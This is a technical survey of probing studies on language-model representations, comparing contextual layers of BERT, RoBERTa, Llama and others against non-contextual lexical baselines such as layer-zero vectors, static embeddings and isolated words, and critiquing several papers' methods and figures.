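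For each class, they trained a yes-or-no probe with one hidden layer. They held out about half of the 88,499 annotated words for testing, so the probe could not memorise those words' classes. They sampled up to 100 sentences for each combination of a word and a class, and counted the combination as correct if the probe was right in at least half of those sentences. The scores below are micro-averaged F1 on the test words, with BERT-base's layers numbered from 1.

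| Vector | F1 |
|---|---|
| *One vector per word* | |
| Random | 0.267 |
| BERT, layer zero | 0.652 |
| GloVe | 0.680 |
| word2vec-style vectors trained on the annotated Wikipedia text | 0.787 |
| BERT, averaged over a word's sentences (best layer) | 0.809 |
| *One vector per sentence* | |
| Average of the sentence's layer-zero vectors | 0.670 |
| Average of the sentence's fastText vectors | 0.707 |
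| BERT, layer 1 | 0.645 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.737 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 0.810 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.831 |

The score rises at every layer, with the largest increase (0.043) between the first and the second. The last two layers add almost nothing. BERT's first layer scores lower than a plain average of the sentence's input vectors, but the last layer beats that average by 0.16.

The best single vector per word scores 0.809, close to the best contextual layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT's strength may come mainly from learning good representations rather than from adapting them to each sentence. But the small gap doesn't show that context matters little for identifying a sense, because the two scores come from different tests. In the word-level test, a vector for "apple" passes if the probe finds both of the word's classes in it, food and organisation. Only the sentence-level test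 requires the probe to choose between them.

Zhao and colleagues also limited how much of the sentence BERT received. With no surrounding words, all of its layers scored similarly badly. The conditional probing experiments lacked this stricter baseline. Here, at least, the upper layers do better because of the surrounding words, not because of further processing of the word alone. Adding two to four words on each side brought most of the improvement. In "The Azande speak Zande", the probe classified "Zande" as a language instead of a people once the input included "speak".

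In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to part-of-speech tags. They trained all of BERT's weights on Penn Treebank tagging, instead of training a probe on a frozen model, and limited how far each word could attend.

| Words on each side that a word can attend to | Tagging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 97.3 |
| 4 | 97.5 |
| 8 | 97.6 |
| All | 97.7 |

Without any context, a fully trained BERT does no better than a table that gives each word its most frequent tag, which is about 90% accurate. Context adds the other 9.1 points, and a window of two words supplies 8.7 of them. But the window limited each layer separately, so information could still travel up to 24 positions through twelve layers. The results therefore show that each layer can use a short window, but not that two neighbouring words are enough overall.

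Sense classes test the use of context more directly than tags do, but they cover a narrow range of language. Locations, people and organisations make up 62% of the test combinations, so the task is largely sorting names. Some sentences give too little context to determine the class. Zhao and colleagues cite "Chase also said he wanted Imperioli because he had been in Goodfellas", which gives little sign that Goodfellas is a film. BERT also did poorly on rare words that it splits into many pieces, such as "glutamate".

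### Repeated items in edge probing

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for shortcuts in 17 datasets, covering ten tasks, that Tenney and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had used. They found that in nearly all of the datasets, many test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test set without using the sentence.

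They measured this with three rules that need no vectors. The exact rule applies to test items that appear in training with only one label. The frequency rule guesses from the distribution of an item's training labels. The uniform rule, intended as a baseline, picks a label at random. The exact rule solved 98% of OntoNotes part-of-speech items, 71% of OntoNotes entities, 38% of dependency labels in web text and 32% of semantic roles, but only 3% of relations.

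Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Common words such as "that" have several tags, so 98% of tokens cannot belong to words with only one tag. The exact rule probably counts any item that occurs in training with the same label. The uniform rule also solves more items than the frequency rule in 15 of the 17 datasets, which should not happen if both work as described. Results based on the exact rule are easier to interpret because the purpose of removing items that occur in training is clear.

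To see whether probes use these shortcuts, Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the solvable items from the test sets and scored the same probes again. They probed the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa and of copies with random weights, and reported the drop as a share of the original accuracy:

drop = 100 × (original − filtered) / original

The random copies lost a larger share than the trained models on 11 of the 17 datasets, and on 8 of those the drop was more than twice as large. The table shows BERT's lead over its random copy with a one-hidden-layer probe. The leads on all items are calculated from the filtered scores and the reported drops.

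| Task | Items removed (%) | BERT's lead, all items (points) | BERT's lead, remaining items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, OntoNotes | 98.1 | 17.4 | 55.0 |
| Phrase chunks | 89.9 | 20.5 | 34.7 |
| Entities, OntoNotes | 70.5 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| Constituents | 45.0 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Whether two words are linked, web text | 42.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency labels, web text | 38.0 | 28.3 | 38.1 |
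| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Coreference, Winograd-style | 29.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Relations | 3.4 | 39.5 | 39.0 |

OntoNotes coreference is omitted because 78% of its test items have the same answer, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra had to rebalance it. On the rebalanced set, after filtering, BERT scores 85.9% and a copy with random weights scores 73.1%.

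The lead grows most on parts of speech, chunks and entities, the tasks with the most repeated items. It hardly changes on relations and proto-roles, where there was little to remove. The exception is deciding whether two words are linked, where the filter removed 42% of the items but the lead shrank slightly. Ray Choudhury and Kalra do not explain this. Possibly the probes gained little from remembering pairs, because the identity of two words is a poor guide to whether they are linked, as Hewitt and Manning found with vectors for isolated words.

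Linear probes scored low on this task because Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of the two words into one, and a linear probe on an average cannot check whether the two words fit together. On the Penn Treebank, BERT scored 64.5% with the linear probe and its random copy scored 63.1%. With a hidden layer added to the probe, they scored 86.7% and 80.1%.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that dataset bias is much of the reason earlier studies found so little difference between trained and random encoders, and that researchers with large datasets may not need minimum description length probes to separate them. They reason that the code length needed to describe a simple probe with p weights is roughly (p/2) log n for n examples, whichever encoder supplied the vectors. This holds for large n, but description length can also reflect how quickly a probe learns from few examples, which final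 accuracy does not.

The reported numbers only partly support the claim about bias. Before any filtering, BERT led its random copy by 17.4 points on OntoNotes tags. Since 98% of the items were repeats, its lead on those repeats must have been nearly 17 points. The repeated items made the difference look smaller than it is on unfamiliar items, but they did not hide it.

For OntoNotes tags, the filter leaves only about 4,100 of 212,000 tokens. If the exact rule works as it seems to, these are words that the probe never saw in training and words with a tag that they never had there. A probe that relies on a word's usual tag must fail on the second kind. The random copy scores 28.0% on these tokens and BERT scores 83.0%. These scores measure how the two handle exceptions, which are a small part of ordinary tagging.

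A random encoder is not a lexical baseline either, because its vectors lack the similarities between words that a trained layer zero provides. Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not test layer zero or static embeddings on their filtered sets. Their results show how much a probe loses when it can't use remembered labels, but not how much of BERT's 55-point lead a good word vector would also achieve.

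## Non-contextual baselines for large language models, up to 2026

The baselines of the 2010s assume that each word has one context-independent vector and that the probe receives the vector of the word it labels. These assumptions worked well enough for ELMo on the Penn Treebank, but they often fail for the large language models released since 2023, whose input is split into pieces of words. Researchers also often probe these models for properties of a whole text, such as whether it expresses envy, so no single word is the obvious baseline.

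### Words without a vector of their own

Large language models read text as subwords from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 entries, including many symbols and word fragments. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, matched this vocabulary against a list of 37,058 English words that people had rated for concreteness and found entries for only 12,334, or a third. For the other words, the model stores vectors only for their pieces.

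Common words can have several static vectors, whereas some others have none. RoBERTa, for example, has separate vocabulary entries, each with its own vector, for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", and for the same word with and without a space in front of it.

Researchers usually represent a split word by the average of its pieces or by the last piece. With either choice, the model's assembly of the pieces into a word can look like an effect of context, as in the conditional probing experiments. The last piece is the worse choice at layer zero, because for "glumly" it may be "ly", which suggests an adverb but gives no information about mood.

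Researchers have four main ways to build a baseline without context. When the probed property belongs to a whole text, they also choose whether to give the probe the last subword's vector or an average over the text.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Layer zero at one position | The stored vector of one subword | It may miss most of the word, or the words that matter |
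| Layer zero averaged over the text | The stored vectors of all the subwords, without their order | It includes other words, so it does not isolate a single word |
| The word run through the model alone | The model's own vector for a one-word input, at any layer | One-word texts are unusual inputs |
| External static embeddings | A word2vec, GloVe or fastText vector | Differences in training text and method add to the gap |

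Averaging layer zero is in effect the bag-of-words baseline from edge probing, applied to a whole text.

### One concept, two layer-zero baselines

The choice between the first two rows can change a result completely. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) in the internal vectors of language models. They wanted probes that could monitor, with little compute, which concepts a model is representing while it runs.

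The researchers took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books as templates. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write pairs of texts modelled on a template, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently, and "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. GPT-4o then labelled every text again under a separate prompt, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, so guessing scores 50%. The datasets had between 8,296 and 15,350 texts, with a fifth held out for testing.

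One study trained probes on every layer of seven models, using either the last subword's vector or the average vector over the text. The table shows the results for ambition in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

| Vector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer zero, last subword | about 50 |
| Layer zero, average over the text | 87 |
| Layer 1, last subword | 81 |
| Layer 15, last subword | 91 |
| Layer 32, last subword | 92 |

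Both example texts end in a full stop, which has the same stored vector in every text, so Abdelwahab and colleagues expected the last-subword probe to fail at layer zero. The probe at that layer meets the definition of a lexical baseline, but its input, the full stop, has nothing to do with the label.

Layer 32 gains 42 points over that baseline and removes 84% of the errors. Over the averaged baseline, it gains 5 points and removes 38%. The second comparison slightly understates what the upper layers contribute, because averaging contextual vectors worked better than using the last subword at most depths. Even so, the averaged baseline achieves most of the apparent gain from context without any contextual layer.

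The averaged baseline does so well because a linear probe on an average is a word-scoring system. With e(xᵢ) for the stored vector of the i-th of N subwords, the probe computes

w · (1/N) Σᵢ e(xᵢ) + b = (1/N) Σᵢ w · e(xᵢ) + b

The probe scores each subword x and averages the scores. The score is w · e(x), where w is the probe's weight vector and e(x) is the subword's input embedding, so a subword gets the same score wherever it occurs. The probe can learn that "aim", "reach" and "million" suggest ambition. It can also score subwords that never occurred in its training data, because similar subwords have similar embeddings. Llama models do not add position vectors to their inputs, so word order does not affect the average.

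### Vocabulary as the rival explanation

Abdelwahab and colleagues concluded from the scores above 50% that the models infer the concepts. They supported this with two controls. Scrambling the training inputs or the labels reduced accuracy to about 50% at every layer. Compressing the vectors so that the probe had 40 weights instead of 4,096 left accuracy at 75% or more in Llama-3-8B.

These controls test whether the probe learned the task by itself, a concern that goes back to Hewitt and Liang, but not whether it detects a concept or just particular words. A probe that only counted ambitious words would also fail on scrambled inputs, and it might well still work after compression.

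The rise from 50% to 81% after a single layer shows that the model moves information from the earlier words to the end of the text, but that information could be a summary of the words rather than an inference about the character's motives. The same doubt applies to any study that finds a concept in a deep layer and compares it only with chance or with layer zero at the last position. The words alone may be enough to predict the label, and a matched bag-of-words baseline is the simplest way to check.

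Abdelwahab and colleagues used longer texts to test whether concept inference goes beyond a bag of words. They generated 50 stories per concept, each with three ten-sentence paragraphs and two linking sentences. Only the linking sentences expressed the concept. At layer 13, the output of the last-subword probe for ambition rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all the vectors so far did not show this pattern. They took this as evidence that concept inference does go beyond a bag of words.

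This evidence is weaker than it looks because the running average dilutes the linking sentences. The first linking sentence is the eleventh in the story, so its words make up roughly an eleventh of the average, and the second makes up about a twenty-second. Any signal would fade, including a contextual one from the layer-13 vectors used here. A fairer test would average the layer-zero vectors of the current sentence only. If the linking sentences contain words such as "aim", that baseline might track the concept too.

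Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns in the generated texts may give away the label. For example, a model asked to write an ambitious sentence will use words associated with ambition. One remedy would be to build each pair from the same words in a different order, so that the averaged baseline is at chance by design.

### What the stored vectors contain

An accuracy of 87% from averaged input vectors is less surprising given how much information a model stores about each subword. Grindrod and Grindrod grouped the input vectors of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters by similarity and read through them. They discounted 74 clusters, 59 of which contained only symbols and word parts. Many of the rest reflected grammar, with some containing only adjectives, only verbs or only adverbs, and others containing words ending in "-ing", "-ed" or "-ly".

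Another 67 clusters clearly grouped words by meaning, with categories including family relations, body parts, clothing, occupations and political names. One contained "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting", and another "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing".

They then tested the clusters against published word ratings. For each cluster, they compared the spread of ratings with that of 100,000 random sets of the same size, and counted the cluster as sensitive if its spread was less likely than practically all of them. Sixty clusters were sensitive to concreteness, 36 to the age at which people learn a word, 27 to valence (how pleasant a word is), 9 to iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning) and 6 to taboo. In the cluster of negative words, for example, about 79% of the 340 rated words fall in the lowest three of eight valence bands, compared with 18% of all rated words.

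Grindrod and Grindrod point out that some of this sensitivity is indirect. The medical cluster is sensitive to taboo, presumably because words such as "cancer" have high taboo ratings. They also discount three of the results as sampling errors in clusters with very few ratings. The reason for the grouping matters little for a baseline, though. Even in RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, a probe on layer zero can use part of speech, word endings and a good deal of meaning.

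### The word run through the model alone

Running a word through the model by itself avoids the problem of split words, because the upper layers can assemble the pieces.

In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this baseline on BERT and on Sheared-Llama, a version of Llama cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. They took the target word's vector from the final layer, averaging over the word's pieces if it had several, and trained a small neural network to predict four properties. Telicity is whether a verb's event has a natural endpoint, and duration separates ongoing events from states. The other two are human ratings of how concrete a word is in a particular sentence and how strongly it involves each of eleven kinds of sensory or bodily experience. The first two rows of the table give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give the correlation with the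 human ratings.

| Property | BERT-base, in a sentence | BERT-base, word alone | Sheared-Llama, in a sentence | Sheared-Llama, word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telicity | 82.9 | 74.8 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Duration | 91.7 | 83.0 | 90.7 | 83.6 |
| Concreteness | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sensory and bodily experience | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For Sheared-Llama, sentence context adds about 7 points of accuracy over the verb alone on both verb properties, which removes 29% of the errors on telicity and 43% on duration. If chance accuracy on telicity is 50%, the verb alone provides 25 of the full probe's 32 points above chance. The ratings are less certain because the test sets had only 87 and 90 sentences.

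Sheared-Llama's gain on telicity is surprisingly large. Telicity often depends on the object, since "ate an apple" has an endpoint and "ate apples" does not. In English the object usually follows the verb, so a left-to-right model's vector for "ate" cannot reflect it. BERT's vector can, yet BERT gains only about one point more. The words before the verb may explain part of the gain, and the one-word input may also put Sheared-Llama at a disadvantage, which would inflate the gain.

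Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They probed ten models, five of them left-to-right models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, valence, concreteness and how quickly people recognise the word. They obtained a vector for each of 9,966 words in three ways:

- They ran the word alone.
- They put it in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
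- They averaged its vectors over 50 sentences from web text.

At each layer, they trained a linear regression on 4,000 words at a time to predict the human scores, then subtracted the R² that the same regression reached on shuffled scores. This measure resembles Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Putting the word in context instead of presenting it alone raised the median by 0.112 and improved the predictions for all 58 properties. Averaging over 50 sentences did better than using the fixed question, though they consider the question a good substitute that needs less compute.

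Tikhomirova and Wulff infer that these properties rely on contextual processing to become accessible to a linear probe. The sentence does not contribute to the label, however, because the scores belong to word types. "Love" has the same valence rating wherever it occurs, so there is no ambiguity for a sentence to resolve. The fixed question is identical for every word, so it carries no information about any of them. If it improves the prediction, the reason must be that the model processes a word differently in an ordinary sentence. The 50-sentence average is also one fixed vector per word type, much like the averaged BERT vectors that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2020.

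The isolated word is therefore too weak a baseline, at least for these properties, and makes context look more important than it is. Some of the 7 points in Feng and colleagues' results may have the same cause. A fixed neutral sentence around the word would be a fairer baseline because it gives the model normal input without adding information.

The extraction method also changed which layers scored best. Isolated words gave sharper peaks in later layers, while words in context kept 80% to 90% of the peak score over much of the network. Scores for frequency peaked in earlier layers than scores for valence and concreteness. The final layer was never the best for any property and model, so studies that probe only that layer, as Feng and colleagues did, may understate what both the word and the sentence contribute.

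### How long the word stays readable

A probe on a deep layer can use a word's usual label only if the word's identity is still recoverable from that layer. In BERT and ELMo, word identity became harder to recover with depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether this also happens in the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and in two models trained to produce embeddings for search and comparison.

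For each layer, a linear probe trained on Wikipedia text predicts the input subword from its vector h. The probe computes z = Wh + b and picks the subword from the whole vocabulary whose stored input vector has the highest cosine similarity to z. This is much harder than Brunner and colleagues' test on BERT, where the only candidates were the other tokens in the sentence.

The probes identified the subword accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately in roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the output. In the middle layers of these models, therefore, subtracting a layer-zero baseline is most likely to penalise a vector for losing the word, and conditional probing should make the most difference.

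Rizwan and colleagues also measured how much the similarity between two texts depends on shared words. They used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. The test succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures were most frequent in the middle layers, where the exact subword was hardest to read. Perhaps these layers keep an approximate version of each word, which is enough to make texts with shared words similar but not enough to identify one entry in a large vocabulary.

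Even the embedding models did poorly when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, although they separated paraphrases from distractors almost perfectly when it changed a named entity. BERTScore, which grades a summary by comparing its contextual vectors with those of a reference, also scored a misleading text with overlapping words at least as high as the correct summary in 64% of cases. A language model generated these misleading texts to test sensitivity to wording, so the rate on ordinary summaries would probably be lower.

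These results seem to conflict with a well-known estimate from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh collected the vectors of the same word in many sentences from ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and calculated that one fixed vector per word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance among them. If a static vector explains so little of a contextual one, we would expect it to predict little about the labels too.

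The two quantities are different, however, because variance counts every direction in the vector equally, while a probe needs only the directions that matter for its label. If one number in a 100-number vector always marks the word as a noun, and the other 99 change from sentence to sentence by a similar amount, a fixed vector would account for about 1% of each vector but contain all of the information about the tag. Ethayarajh's figure is good evidence that replacing contextual vectors with static ones loses information, but it does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the word.

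In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how context moves word vectors in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They recorded vectors for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, which asked, for instance, about a word's category or sensory properties, and then subtracted the neutral vector from each of the others. The most common direction of movement explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these shifts, so context does not push all words the same way. In the four models with detailed figures, words with many close neighbours in word2vec's space tended to move less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32). Subtracting an average effect of context from a contextual vector therefore does not recover a context-free word vector. Hu and colleagues did not predict any labels from these vectors, so their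 results do not show how the movement affects a probe.

### Tags, dependencies and roles since 2023

Little published work repeats the classic tasks on current models with a lexical baseline. Semantic roles appear to be missing altogether. The nearest studies cover parts of the question:

- On morphology, Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained classifiers on older and newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection. They found that inflection was about equally easy to read at every layer, as one would expect if most of it is already in the word's form.
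- On dependencies, Vigneaux and colleagues' largest model was GPT-J, from 2021, and they measured the effect of distance between words rather than a gain over layer zero.
- On parts of speech, Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 method, LLM2Vec, that retrains left-to-right models to attend in both directions and improved their tagging. The improvement is over the same model without the retraining, so it measures the value of the words to the right, not of context as a whole.

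A replication would have to handle the lack of information about later words in each word's vector. Feng and colleagues probed Llama 2 7B on Klafka and Ettinger's five-word sentences. From the vector of "the" before the subject, the probe identified whether the subject was animate 54.7% of the time, close to chance. From the subject onwards, it was right at least 96% of the time. Probing each word at its own position would therefore understate what the model represents about dependencies. Using the vector of the sentence's last word would avoid this, but the probe would then need an input indicating which word to label.

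The missing experiments probably matter less for part-of-speech tags, because Pimentel and colleagues' results showed that the word alone predicts English tags so well that a model of any size can add little. The word alone predicts dependency labels and semantic roles less well, so a larger model could in principle gain more there than BERT did.
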